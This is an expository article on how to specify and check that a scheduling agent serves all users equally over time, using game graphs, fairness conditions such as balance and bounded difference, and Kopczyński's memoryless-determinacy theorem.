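# Guaranteeing that an agent serves all users equally over time: specification, advance checking and runtime enforcement

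## What does it mean to serve users equally over time?

Some decision-makers repeat the same kind of choice for as long as they exist. An operating system chooses which program runs next on a processor, thousands of times a second. A railway chooses which employee takes which duty, week after week. Gachet and Meunier, in *Balanced Assignments of Periodic Tasks*, studied the railway version in a collaboration with the French company SNCF: how to assign recurring tasks so that, in the long term, each employee performs each task equally often. Fairness of this kind is a matter of counts. One counts how often each party gets its turn and compares the counts as time goes on. (Group fairness measures such as demographic parity, which compare rates of favourable decisions between groups of people, are close relatives with a literature of their own.)

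The agent makes the decisions, and it must treat its users equally. A user may be a person, but in much of the literature it is a running program that waits for the processor. The subject belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science in which people prove, before a system runs, that it will meet its specification. Here the proof must cover a run that never stops and must hold even though the agent controls only part of what happens.

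### The game graph

The usual model is a game on a finite graph. *Quantitative Fairness Games* (Bianco, Faella and colleagues, 2010) sets up the version that matters most here. The nodes are the states the system can be in, and the edges are steps from one state to the next. Every node has at least one edge leading out, so a run never gets stuck. Each node belongs either to the agent or to the environment, which stands for everything the agent does not control. When the run reaches a node, its owner picks the next edge. Each edge also has a colour, a number from 1 to k, that identifies which of the k users is served when the run takes that edge.

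A run of the game is an infinite path, or play. The colours along a play form an infinite sequence, such as 1, 2, 2, 3, 1 and so on. All the fairness requirements below are conditions only on that sequence. The model does not include how long a service takes or how badly a user needed it unless somebody builds that information into the graph.

Many real steps serve no user and so have no colour. Bianco and colleagues replace each uncoloured step with a chain of k edges, one of each colour. Every user's count goes up by one, so the gaps between counts are the same at the end of the chain as at the start. Partway through, one user may be ahead of another by one more than before. This can raise a bound on the gap by one, but it does no other harm as long as the aim is equality.

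A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next choice from the history so far, including the other player's moves. The agent can therefore react to the environment's past moves but does not know its future ones. Once each side has a strategy, exactly one play results. The agent's strategy is winning if the endless sequence of colours is fair in every such play, whatever strategy the environment follows. In this theory, fairness is guaranteed if the agent has a winning strategy.

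Designers treat the environment as an opponent because they may not know how it will behave, not because it is hostile. Bianco and colleagues give the example of a main scheduler that decides which large operation to run, while lower schedulers decide how to carry out its parts. The designer of the main scheduler may know nothing about how the lower schedulers choose. A strategy that wins against an opponent will work with any of them, including ones that nobody has written yet. This approach is pessimistic, since a pattern of behaviour that would never occur in practice can be enough to rule out every winning strategy.

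### Two jobs and one lock

Bianco and colleagues illustrate the model with two copies of a small program, treated as two jobs on one machine. On each pass through an endless loop, a job requests a lock that only one job can hold at a time, tests a condition, calls a function once or twice depending on the result, and releases the lock. A scheduler grants the lock. It can keep a job waiting, but it cannot interrupt a job that holds the lock, and it cannot predict the test's result. The aim is for both jobs to call the function equally often.

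This example can be written as a small game graph in which the scheduler is the agent. The scheduler owns one node, the state in which both jobs are waiting for the lock, and that node has one outgoing edge for each job. After either choice, the play soon reaches a node owned by the environment, where one edge leads to a single call and the other to two calls in a row. Each call is an edge in the colour of the job that makes it. The lock is then released, and the play returns to the scheduler's node.

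One rule that wins this game is to give the lock to the job that has made fewer calls so far, or to either job if they are level. Let d be job 1's calls minus job 2's calls when the lock is free. It starts at 0, and the first turn takes it to 1 or 2 if job 1 gets the lock, or to −1 or −2 if job 2 does. When d is positive, job 2 gets the lock, which takes d from 1 to 0 or −1, and from 2 to 1 or 0. Negative values work the same way with the jobs swapped. So d always stays between −2 and 2, and during a turn it only passes through values in between. The count difference, which is the number of times one user has been served minus the number for another, therefore never exceeds 2.

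No scheduler can do better than 2 here, because the environment can make whichever job gets the lock first call the function twice immediately.

The scheduler needs some memory of the past to follow the rule. A memoryless strategy's choice depends only on the current node, and the scheduler has just one node, so it would make the same choice every time. One job would get the lock forever, and the other would never call the function.

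Memory doesn't help a scheduler serve jobs equally if it stores the wrong information. Suppose a scheduler remembers which of two jobs had the lock last and alternates between them. The environment can let job 1 call the function twice on each of its turns and job 2 only once. After 100 turns each, job 1 has made 200 calls and job 2 has made 100. The gap grows by one call every round, and the shares settle at two thirds and one third. The scheduler therefore fails the requirement of equal calls, even though it gives both jobs the same number of turns.

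However, the scheduler can store just the difference d instead of two counts that grow forever. Since d has only five possible values, it fits into three bits. *State Complexity of Chromatic Memory in Infinite-Duration Games* (2022) calls such strategies finite-memory, meaning that they never store more than some fixed number of bits during the play. The formal definition, as in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022), has a set of memory states, an initial state, and an update function that computes the next memory state from the current one and the edge the play has just taken. A memoryless strategy is the special case with a single memory state.

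### The requirements

Write N(a, n) for the number of times user a has had service in the first n steps of a play.

The oldest and weakest requirement is that every user gets service infinitely often, meaning that N(a, n) grows without limit for every user a. It comes from the study of concurrent programs, in which several processes take turns acting on a shared state. *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi, 1981) considers a program with two processes. One sets a variable to false, and the other loops, doing nothing, for as long as the variable is true. The program never ends if only the second process runs, but it ends under any schedule that eventually runs the first. A proof that programs like this finish must therefore exclude schedules that starve a process. The paper calls an infinite execution "impartial" if every process acts infinitely often.

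Real processes cannot always act, so Lehmann and colleagues also introduced conditional versions. One, which they called justice, requires a process to act infinitely often if it is continuously able to act from some point on. Justice is too weak when processes share locks. A job may wait for a lock while another job repeatedly takes and releases it. The waiting job can act only when the lock is free, so it is never continuously able to act, and justice allows an execution that shuts it out forever. Their stronger condition requires a process to act infinitely often if it is able to act infinitely often, even with interruptions. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, call these two conditions by their usual modern names, weak and strong fairness, and order a dozen variants from the literature by strength.

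The equal-service requirements that follow make no allowance for times when the agent could not have served a user. If no edge out of the current node has user 3's colour, the agent cannot serve user 3 there, but user 3's count still falls behind.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner distinguish two roles for fairness. It may be part of a specification, so that whoever builds the system must ensure that only fair runs occur, or it may be an assumption in a proof, so that the conclusion holds only as long as the system happens to behave fairly. Lehmann and colleagues used it as an assumption under which a program finishes. In the games of Bianco and colleagues, it is part of the specification, because equal service is the goal the agent has to achieve.

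Serving every user infinitely often is a weak requirement. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger give the example of a schedule that runs 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, with one more 1 before each new 2. User 2 is served infinitely often, but each wait is longer than the last. User 2's 99th service is the 5,049th overall, so its share by then is under 2 per cent, and it keeps falling toward zero.

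Their remedy, published in full in 1998, is a bound on waiting. When every user can be served at any time, finitary fairness means that there is a number w such that any w consecutive steps include at least one service for each user. In symbols, N(a, n + w) − N(a, n) ≥ 1 for every user a and every n. The number w can be arbitrarily large and need not be known in advance.

It is reasonable to require a fixed bound on waiting because real schedulers already meet it if they are fair at all. Suppose a scheduler has m internal states and leaves some user out for more than m steps in a row. It must then pass through the same state twice during that stretch. It could repeat whatever it did between the two visits forever, and so shut that user out permanently. A scheduler with finitely many states that permits only fair schedules must therefore keep every wait within a fixed bound. The bound also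 affects what distributed systems can do. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that under ordinary fairness, processes in a distributed system without timing guarantees cannot be sure of agreeing on a common value if one of them fails. Alur and Henzinger point out that agreement can be guaranteed under finitary fairness. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) applies finitary fairness to programs that make random choices.

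Service can be unequal even when there is a limit on how long each user waits. If the schedule 1, 1, 2 repeats forever, no one waits more than two steps, but user 1 is served twice as often as user 2. *Balanced Paths in Colored Graphs* (Bianco, Faella and colleagues, 2009) therefore introduces two requirements that compare users with one another.

A play is balanced if each of the k users gets service with limiting frequency 1/k:

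N(a, n) / n → 1/k as n → ∞, for every user a.

A play has bounded difference if some constant C limits every count difference at every moment:

|N(a, n) − N(b, n)| ≤ C for all users a and b and every n.

A play is balanced exactly when the difference between any two users' counts, divided by the number of steps n, tends to zero. The differences may therefore grow without limit, provided they grow more slowly than n. For example, if one user leads another by 1,000 after a million steps, the lead is 0.1% of the steps taken, which is acceptable as long as that percentage keeps shrinking toward zero. Bounded difference, by contrast, rules out any lead that grows without limit, however slowly.

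The 2010 paper added a version with priorities. Each user a has a target f(a), and the targets add up to 1. A play meets the frequency-f requirement if N(a, n)/n → f(a) for every user a. Balance is the special case in which every target is 1/k. In the lock example, the scheduler can reach unequal targets with much the same rule as before, by giving the lock to whichever job is further behind its share. But we have to count only the calls, because the padding trick for uncoloured steps adds the same amount to every user, which leaves equal shares equal but pulls unequal ones closer together.

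Balance, bounded difference and frequency-f do not depend on how a play begins. If a million 1s are added to the front of a balanced sequence, it is still balanced. A sequence with bounded difference also keeps that property, since a larger C can absorb the million. The constant may even vary from one play to another under the same strategy. This is a weakness for anyone who uses a system for a finite time, because knowing that the gap is bounded does not tell them how large it can get. Stating a specific bound solves this, and the lock scheduler is a good one because its bound is 2.

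### Which requirement implies which

Bounded difference is the strongest of the four conditions that treat users alike, and it implies balance. For any user a, the differences N(a, n) − N(b, n), summed over all users b, equal k·N(a, n) − n, because the counts of all users add up to n. The term with b = a is zero, and each of the other k − 1 terms is at most C in absolute value. Dividing by kn shows that N(a, n)/n is within (k − 1)C/(kn) of 1/k, and this margin goes to zero as n grows. In the lock example, k and C are both 2, so the margin is 1/n. After 1,000 calls in total, each job has made between 499 and 501.

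Keeping every user's lead over every other between −C and C also implies finitary fairness. Suppose user a goes m steps without service. The other k − 1 users have had m services between them, so at least one of them has had m/(k − 1) or more, and its lead over a has risen by at least that much. A lead that must stay between −C and C can rise by at most 2C, so m cannot exceed 2C(k − 1). For the two jobs this limit is four calls, and it can be reached. Job 2 can start two calls behind, draw level with a double call, win the tie and make another double call, all while job 1 waits.

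Balance and finitary fairness each imply that every user gets service infinitely often. A user who stopped getting service would have a frequency of zero, which violates balance, and an endless wait, which violates finitary fairness. Frequency-f implies the same if every user's target is above zero, but it lets the agent ignore a user whose target is zero.

Neither balance nor finitary fairness implies the other, so the four requirements cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Sequences for two users are enough to show this.

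| Sequence | Infinitely often | Finitary (bounded waits) | Balanced | Bounded difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, … | yes | no | no | no |
| 1, 1, 2 repeated | yes | yes | no | no |
| a fair coin picks the user at each step | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1, 2 repeated, with an extra 1 at ever longer intervals | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 2 repeated | yes | yes | yes | yes |

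The entries for the coin hold with probability 1. Alur and Henzinger observe that a coin-tossing scheduler produces a fair schedule with probability 1 but bounded waits with probability 0, because arbitrarily long runs of heads are certain to occur eventually. The shares still tend to one half, by the law of large numbers. To guarantee equal shares and bounded waits, a specification must therefore require both, or require bounded difference, which implies them. The fourth row shows that equal shares and bounded waits together do not guarantee bounded difference. Bianco and colleagues give an example with three users that is also balanced, but its gaps and waits both grow without bound.

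Bianco and colleagues (2010) write that every colour has a positive frequency under finitary fairness, which needs a small correction. If every w steps include a service for user a, then a's share cannot stay below 1/w in the long run, but it need not converge. Suppose the agent repeats 1, 1, 2 for a while, then 1, 2, 2 for twice as long, then 1, 1, 2 for twice as long again, and so on. No user ever waits long, yet user 1's share keeps swinging between about 4/9 and 5/9, so it has no limiting frequency.

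### How hard is it to tell whether a fair strategy exists?

Given a game graph and one of these requirements, a designer wants to know whether the agent has a winning strategy. Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions like this one by how quickly the time to answer them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

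Satisfiability is the standard example of a question that may lie outside P. It is the question of whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" is true when x and z are true and y is false. With three variables, one can try all eight settings, but with 30 there are over a billion, and each further variable doubles the number. Checking a proposed setting is still easy. NP is the class of questions like this, where every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

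For problems in coNP, "no" answers have short proofs. For example, the same formula is not true under every setting of its variables, and one setting is enough to prove this, because the first bracket is false when x and y are both false. It is much less clear what a short proof of a "yes" would look like, since in general it seems necessary to check every setting. Similarly, the question about fair strategies is whether the agent can cope with everything the environment might do, so one thing it cannot cope with is enough to prove a "no".

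A problem is complete for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. The complete problems are the hardest in their class. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and deciding whether a formula is true under every setting of its variables is coNP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in coNP. It would also yield one for every problem in NP, because reversing an algorithm's yes-or-no answer solves the opposite problem. This would prove that P equals NP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, but most researchers expect that it does not, in which case no coNP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

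"Hard" in this sense means only that the running time grows faster than any polynomial. Many researchers used to assume the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which satisfiability takes time exponential in the number n of variables even when each bracket contains at most three of them. In October 2026, as Aaronson reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026), an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). The saving is modest. Ignoring constants, it divides the exponent by a little under four at a million variables, and the running time still grows far faster than any polynomial. The refutation therefore does not change the theory of NP-completeness and coNP-completeness.

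Bianco and colleagues show that deciding whether the agent has a winning strategy is coNP-complete for three fairness conditions, namely balance, bounded difference and frequency-f. The environment makes the problem hard. When the agent owns every node, the question is only whether the graph contains a suitable infinite path, and *Balanced Paths in Colored Graphs* gives a polynomial-time method for answering it for both balance and bounded difference.

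## When can an agent that controls every choice treat users equally?

When the agent picks every edge, it can win exactly when the graph contains a fair infinite path from the starting node.

The weaker requirements depend only on which nodes can reach one another. A strongly connected component, or component, is a set of nodes that can all reach one another and that can't be enlarged without losing this property. Every infinite path in a finite graph eventually stays inside one component, because the nodes it visits infinitely often can all reach one another. If the agent can reach a component that contains an edge of every colour, it can repeat a fixed route through all of those edges forever, so every user gets service infinitely often and with bounded waits. If it can't reach such a component, at least one user's service eventually stops, whatever the agent does.

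Equal service also depends on proportions. A component may have edges for both user 1 and user 2 but still force the agent to serve user 1 twice as often as user 2.

### A system of equations

Bianco and colleagues turn the question of proportions into a system of linear equations. Each edge e has an unknown x(e), its load, which stands for how often the path uses the edge relative to the others. Write L(a) for the total load on the edges of colour a. The loads must meet these conditions:

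- At every node, the total load on incoming edges equals the total load on outgoing edges.
- L(a) = L(b) for all users a and b.
- No load is negative, and at least one is above zero.

The condition on nodes holds because a path that enters a node must also leave it. At least one load must be positive because otherwise setting every load to zero would always be a solution.

For frequency-f, the condition on users becomes L(a) − L(b) = (f(a) − f(b)) · L, where L is the total load on all edges. Since the targets add up to 1, this is equivalent to L(a) = f(a) · L for every user. The targets should be rational numbers, so that a computer can take them as input and the system has a rational solution whenever it has any solution.

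Every balanced path gives a solution to the equations. An edge's load after n steps is the number of times the path has used it, divided by n. Arrivals at a node and departures from it differ by at most one, so the total loads entering and leaving it differ by at most 1/n. The total load on edges of each colour is that user's share, which tends to 1/k. The individual loads may keep fluctuating, but they lie between 0 and 1, so they all converge along some increasing sequence of values of n. Their limits satisfy all the equations exactly. Bianco and colleagues prove this differently, by cutting the path into loops. They show that if no mixture of loops has the right proportions, then every mixture differs from them by at least some fixed amount, so the path could never converge to them.

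### From loads to loops, and from loops to a path

A solution fixes how often to use each edge but not the order. To find an order, we break the solution into simple loops, which are closed routes that visit no node twice before returning to their start. We start on any edge with a positive load and keep following edges with positive loads. We can always continue because each node's incoming and outgoing loads are equal. Eventually the route returns to a node it has already visited, which closes a simple loop. We then subtract the smallest load on the loop from each of its edges. Incoming and outgoing loads still match at every node, and at least one more edge has dropped to zero. Repeating this at most as many times as there are edges removes all the load. The solution is therefore a weighted sum of simple loops, and multiplying by a common denominator turns the weights into whole numbers.

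The agent still has to travel between the loops, and the links it takes also serve users, which may upset the balance. Bianco and colleagues solve this by making the agent change loops less and less often. In round r, the agent goes around each loop a number of times equal to r multiplied by the loop's weight, then takes a link to the next loop. After the last loop, it returns to the start. The links add the same number of steps to every round, while the number of steps spent on loops grows in proportion to r. After R rounds, the steps spent on links are proportional to R and the total grows like R², so the links' share of the steps shrinks toward zero.

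The agent is usually partway through a round, and may have finished its laps of one loop without starting on another. This doesn't change the long-run shares either, because each round becomes smaller and smaller relative to the path before it. The shares therefore converge along the whole path, not just at the ends of rounds.

### The loops must be able to reach one another

The construction works only if the agent can move from every loop to the next and back again. It can fail if the starting node has one edge to a node where the agent can only serve user 1 forever, and another to a node where it can only serve user 2 forever. A load of 1 on each of these two loops satisfies all the equations, but the agent can never leave the loop it enters, so no path is balanced.

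Bianco and colleagues include this condition in their theorem about loops, which requires the loops to be mutually reachable. Their system of equations covers the whole graph and omits the condition, so a solution does not by itself prove that a balanced path exists. Solving the system separately for each component the agent can reach, using only the edges inside that component, fixes this. Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) also work one component at a time, on a more general problem, in *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*. In their games, each edge carries a list of numbers, and the long-run average of each number must be at least zero. Balance is the special case in which, for each ordered pair of users (a, b), an edge counts +1 if it serves a, −1 if it serves b, and 0 otherwise. If the averages for (a, b) and (b, a) are both at least zero, both must equal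 zero.

The whole test takes polynomial time. Finding the components is fast, and each system is a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities, possibly with a quantity to minimise or maximise. A linear program can be solved, or shown to have no solution, in polynomial time. The systems stay small because their unknowns belong to edges rather than loops, and a graph can have far more loops than edges. For example, a ring of 30 nodes, with two edges of different colours from each node to the next, has 60 edges but 2³⁰ simple loops, over a billion. The test is also a building block for games in which an environment makes some of the choices.

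### A graph with balanced paths but no bounded difference

Bianco and colleagues give a three-user sequence that is balanced even though its gaps grow without limit. A machine with two modes, A and B, can produce this sequence. In mode A, the machine repeats a lap that serves users 1 and 2. In mode B, its lap serves users 1, 3, 2 and 3. Switching from A to B serves users 1 and 3, and switching back serves user 1 once and then user 3 twice.

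| Route | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lap in mode A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One lap in mode B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Switching from A to B and back | 2 | 0 | 3 |

One lap in each mode serves every user twice. The linear system therefore has a solution, with a load of 1 on the edges of both laps and 0 on the links. The two modes can reach each other, so a balanced path exists.

The sequence follows the construction described above. In block r, the agent makes r laps in mode A, switches to B, makes r laps there and switches back. The block has 6r + 5 steps, of which 2r + 2 serve user 1, 2r serve user 2 and 2r + 3 serve user 3. Each block therefore extends user 3's lead by one service over user 1 and by three over user 2. After 100 blocks, or 30,800 steps, the counts for users 1, 2 and 3 are 10,300, 10,100 and 10,400. User 3 leads user 2 by 300, which is just under 1% of the steps. After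 R blocks, that lead is 3R out of 3R² + 8R steps, so it grows without limit, but as a fraction of the steps it goes to zero.

No path on this graph has bounded difference, however many laps the agent makes in each mode. A lap in either mode serves users 1 and 2 equally often, but every round trip between the modes serves user 1 two more times than user 2, and the agent has no way to close that gap. To keep it bounded, the agent would eventually have to stay in one mode. The gap between user 3 and the others would then keep growing, because mode A never serves user 3 and mode B serves user 3 twice as often as each of the others.

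### Longer waits and growing memory

In block r, user 3 waits 2r + 1 steps while the agent is in mode A. This wait grows with each block, reaching 201 steps in block 100.

On every balanced path in this graph, user 3's waits grow without limit. Balance requires round trips to become rarer, because each one adds 2 to user 1's lead over user 2. It also requires the agent to spend about a third of its steps in mode A, since user 3 gets half of the services in mode B and needs only a third overall. The visits to mode A must therefore get longer without limit as they become rarer, and user 3 gets no service during them. Balance and bounded waits are each possible on this graph, but not together, so a designer who specifies only equal limiting frequencies will get a scheduler with unbounded waits for user 3.

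A balanced strategy for this machine also needs unbounded memory. An agent with finite memory must eventually return to the same node in the same memory state, and then repeat the same route forever. If that route served all users equally often, the path would have bounded difference, which is impossible here. Otherwise, the shares would settle at unequal values.

*Energy mean-payoff games* (Bruyère, Hautem and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which each edge carries two numbers. The running total of the first must never fall below a fixed level, and the long-run average of the second must be at least zero. The graph has two loops whose effects cancel, but each round trip between them lowers the second number's total by two. An agent that repeats a fixed route incurs this loss at a constant rate, so it cannot meet both requirements. If it makes one more lap of each loop in each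 round than in the round before, the average loss tends to zero.

The memory can grow slowly. For the machine with two modes, the agent needs to store little more than the number of the current block and how many laps it has made. The block number is about 100 after 30,800 steps, which fits into seven bits, and about 18,000 after a billion steps, which fits into 15 bits.

A designer could also accept slightly unequal shares and fix the number of laps per visit. The agent then repeats one block forever, with these results:

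| Laps per visit | User 1's share | User 2's share | User 3's share | User 3's longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 18.2% | 45.5% | 3 steps |
| 10 | 33.8% | 30.8% | 35.4% | 21 steps |
| 100 | 33.4% | 33.1% | 33.6% | 201 steps |

Increasing the number of laps from ten to 100 cuts user 2's shortfall below an equal share from 2.6 percentage points to 0.3, but it makes user 3's longest wait almost ten times as long. With any fixed number of laps, user 3's lead over user 2 still grows by three in every block.

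### When is bounded difference possible?

A closed walk is a route that returns to its starting node and may pass through the same node many times. The agent can achieve bounded difference exactly when it can reach a closed walk that serves every user equally often. If it can reach one, it can repeat the walk forever, and the count differences stay bounded because they return to the same values after each repetition.

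For the other direction, suppose that an infinite path keeps every count difference between −C and C. There are only finitely many combinations of a node and count differences in this range, so the path must repeat one. Between the two occurrences, the path returns to the same node with the same differences, so it has completed a closed walk that served everyone equally. This also means that finite memory is always enough for bounded difference when there is no opponent.

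Balance only requires loops with the right proportions to lie in the same component. The links between them can have a load of zero because the agent uses them less and less often. Bounded difference requires the loops to join into a single closed walk, and any links in that walk count toward the totals like all other edges, so the edges with positive loads must be connected. Euler's theorem on walks guarantees that whole-number loads on a connected set of edges can form one closed walk if the load entering each node equals the load leaving it.

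*Balanced Paths in Colored Graphs* gives a polynomial-time method that reduces the problem to linear programming, even though connectedness cannot be written as a linear equation. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) uses a 1988 result by Kosaraju and Sullivan for a more general version, in which each edge carries a list of numbers and the numbers in each position must sum to zero over a closed walk. For equal service, the numbers on an edge are the changes it makes to the count differences.

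One way to carry out the test is to keep discarding edges that cannot belong to the walk:

1. Within one component, use a linear program for each edge to check whether any solution gives it a positive load. Discard the edges that never have one.
2. If no edges remain, there is no suitable closed walk in this part of the graph. If the remaining edges are connected, the sum of the solutions found for them gives the walk.
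3. If the remaining edges fall into separate pieces, any suitable walk must lie within one piece. Repeat the procedure in each piece.

Each time the graph splits, the pieces get smaller, so the procedure ends after polynomially many linear programs. On the two-mode machine, no solution gives the links a positive load, because that would put user 1 ahead of user 2. Removing the links separates the lap in mode A from the lap in mode B. Neither lap serves the three users equally by itself, so the answer is no.

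An example like this needs at least three users. With two, if a balanced path exists, so does a path with bounded difference. If some loop in the balanced path's component serves both users equally, the agent can repeat it. Otherwise the component contains one loop that puts user 1 ahead by p and another that puts user 1 behind by q. Suppose a closed walk through both loops puts user 1 ahead by d in total. Repeating this walk q times puts user 1 ahead by qd, and d extra laps of the second loop cancel this. If the walk puts user 1 behind instead, extra laps of the first loop correct it. With three users there are two independent differences to correct, and a lap that corrects one may leave the other uncorrected or make it worse. Bruyère and colleagues point out a similar change in games with numbers on the edges, where requirements on running totals and on long-run averages are closely related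 if each edge carries a single number, but not if it carries several.

Some graphs have no balanced path, and Bianco and colleagues leave open what the "most balanced" path should mean in that case. One reasonable answer is the path that minimises the largest difference between any two users' long-run shares. We can find it with the same linear system. For each component the agent can reach, we drop the requirement of equal totals, set the total load to 1, and minimise the largest difference between any L(a) and L(b). The agent then goes to the component where this difference is smallest and follows the same construction of ever longer rounds, which gives a path with exactly the shares in the solution.

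## How can the environment prevent equal service?

When the environment owns some of the nodes, it may have a winning strategy, which makes every play unfair whatever the agent does. For balance, bounded difference and frequency-f, if the environment has a winning strategy, it also has a memoryless one, which always takes the same edge out of a given node regardless of what has happened so far. Bianco and colleagues derive this from a theorem that Eryk Kopczyński published in 2006.

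Two variants of the lock example show how much work the theorem saves. In the first, the scheduler has to alternate between the jobs. As shown earlier, this fails when job 1 always calls the function twice and job 2 only once.

In the second variant, a job may keep the lock for up to two turns in a row. The same pattern no longer wins for the environment, because the scheduler can give job 2 two turns for each of job 1's. The environment could change its pattern whenever the scheduler adapts to it, and there are infinitely many ways to do that, but by the theorem we only need to check memoryless strategies. The graph has to record whether a job is on its first or second turn in a row, so the environment has four nodes with two choices each, which makes 16 memoryless strategies. Under every one of them, a job makes at most two calls if it keeps the lock for one turn, and at least two if it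 keeps it for two turns. By mixing short and long stays in a repeating pattern, the scheduler can bring both jobs to an average of exactly two calls per stay. None of the 16 strategies wins, so the environment has no winning strategy, and the scheduler can guarantee bounded difference.

A memoryless strategy that lets the environment prevent equal service would still work if the agent knew it in advance. So whenever an agent can't guarantee equal service, some fixed pattern of behaviour by the environment makes equal service impossible even with perfect foresight, and the environment's unpredictability alone is never the reason.

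### Shuffling fair sequences

The theorem applies to requirements with two properties. One is prefix-independence, which means that a finite beginning does not affect whether the requirement is met. We have already seen that balance, bounded difference and frequency-f have this property.

The other is convexity. A requirement is convex if every shuffle of two sequences that meet it also meets it. To shuffle two infinite sequences, we cut each into finite pieces and take pieces from the two alternately, keeping each sequence in its own order and eventually using all of both. For example, a shuffle of 1, 2, 1, 2, … and 1, 1, 2, 2, … might start with 1 from the first, then 1, 1, 2 from the second, then 2, 1 from the first.

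Bianco and colleagues prove that all three requirements are convex. After n steps, a shuffle of x and y has used the first p steps of x and the first q steps of y, where p + q = n. Each user's count in the shuffle is the sum of the two separate counts:

N(a, n) = Nx(a, p) + Ny(a, q).

The count differences add up in the same way. If they stay within Cx in the first sequence and within Cy in the second, they stay within Cx + Cy in the shuffle, so bounded difference is convex.

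For frequency-f, we subtract the target and divide by n:

N(a, n)/n − f(a) = (p/n) · [Nx(a, p)/p − f(a)] + (q/n) · [Ny(a, q)/q − f(a)].

The shuffle uses every element of both sequences, so p and q both grow without limit and both brackets tend to zero. The factors p/n and q/n are at most 1, so the whole right-hand side also tends to zero. The same argument applies to balance.

Unfair sequences do not have this property, since shuffling the maximally unfair sequences 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … can give 1, 2, 1, 2, …, which is perfectly fair. This difference is why the agent needs memory and the environment doesn't. The lock scheduler has two memoryless strategies, both of which fail, but it wins by switching between them at the right moments. The environment needs an unfair play to win, and it can't produce one by switching between patterns that the agent could handle separately.

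### Kopczyński's theorem

The theorem shows that on any finite game graph with a prefix-independent, convex requirement, either the agent has a winning strategy or the environment has a memoryless one.

Part of this is that the game is determined, meaning that one of the two players must have a winning strategy. If the agent has no winning strategy, each of its strategies fails against some strategy of the environment, but that might be a different one each time. In a determined game, a single environment strategy defeats them all. Kopczyński (2008) notes in *Half-positional Determinacy of Infinite Games* that neither player has a winning strategy in some exotic games.

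Kopczyński's proof is by induction on the number of edges. If every environment node has only one outgoing edge, the environment has only one strategy, which is memoryless. This strategy wins unless the graph contains a fair path from the start. Otherwise, we pick an environment node v with at least two outgoing edges and split these edges into two groups, left and right. This gives two smaller games, one with only the left edges out of v and one with only the right edges. We can assume the theorem holds for both because they have fewer edges.

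Suppose the play starts at v. If the environment wins one of the smaller games, it has a memoryless winning strategy in that game. The same strategy wins the full game, because the agent has no more choices there than in the smaller game.

If instead the agent wins both smaller games, it can win the full game by treating the play as two threads. Whenever the environment leaves v by a left edge, the agent follows its winning strategy for the left game until the play returns to v, ignoring what happened in the right stretches. It handles right edges the same way. Every completed stretch begins and ends at v, so the left stretches join into a valid play of the left game, and the right stretches into a valid play of the right game. If both threads go on forever, each is fair, so their shuffle, the whole play, is fair by convexity. If the environment eventually stops using one side, the rest of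 the play belongs to a single thread, and the play is fair by prefix-independence. The argument extends to other starting nodes because nothing that happens before the play first reaches v affects fairness.

For example, suppose the left edge leads to a node where the agent picks one user and serves them once, and the right edge leads to a node where it picks one user and serves them twice. Both nodes lead back to v. The agent can alternate between the users on each side separately, making the left thread 1, 2, 1, 2, … and the right thread 1, 1, 2, 2, …. User 1's lead is at most 1 in the left thread and 2 in the right thread, so it is at most 3 overall, in whatever order the environment chooses the sides. An agent that always served whoever was behind overall would keep the difference within 2. Separate threads therefore don't give the smallest possible difference, but they are enough to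 prove that a winning strategy exists.

The theorem can fail on an infinite graph. Suppose in each round the environment serves user 1 as many times as it likes, and then the agent serves user 2 as many times as it likes, with a separate path for each number. A memoryless environment serves user 1 the same number of times in every round, and the agent can match it. An environment with memory can make each run of services to user 1 as long as the whole play so far. If user 1's share was close to one half before a run, it is close to three quarters afterwards, so the shares never settle at one half. Kopczyński gives a counterexample of this kind. On a finite graph, the environment can make such runs arbitrarily long only by going around a loop, so it can win without memory by staying in the loop.

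The combination of two convex requirements is also convex, because a shuffle of two sequences that meet both requirements meets each of them. Finitary fairness, which requires bounded waits, is convex too. If everyone gets service within any u consecutive steps of one sequence and within any w consecutive steps of the other, then any u + w consecutive steps of a shuffle include at least u consecutive steps of the first or w of the second, so everyone gets service. The environment therefore needs no memory to defeat an agent that must provide both equal shares and bounded waits.

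Kopczyński conjectured in 2006 that other prefix-independent requirements combine in the same way. That is, if the environment needs no memory to defeat either of two requirements alone, it needs none to defeat their combination. *Energy Games over Totally Ordered Groups* refuted this in 2022 with a pair of such requirements whose combination does take memory to defeat. Some requirements are not convex. *Concurrent games and semi-random determinacy* (2018) gives the example of discounted sums, in which each step counts for less than the one before.

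### A short proof that no agent can succeed

Suppose someone claims that no agent can guarantee equal service on a certain graph. They can prove it in three steps:

1. List one outgoing edge for each environment node. The list is a memoryless strategy, and it is no longer than the description of the graph.
2. Delete every other edge that leaves an environment node. The environment now has no choices left, so the agent in effect controls the whole graph.
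3. Run the polynomial-time path test on what remains, to check that there is no fair path from the starting node.

If there is no fair path, every agent fails against the listed strategy. By the theorem, such a list exists whenever the answer is "no". A list can't prove a false "no", because an agent with a winning strategy could use it against the listed edges to produce a fair path, which the test would detect. Every "no" therefore has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, so the problem is in coNP.

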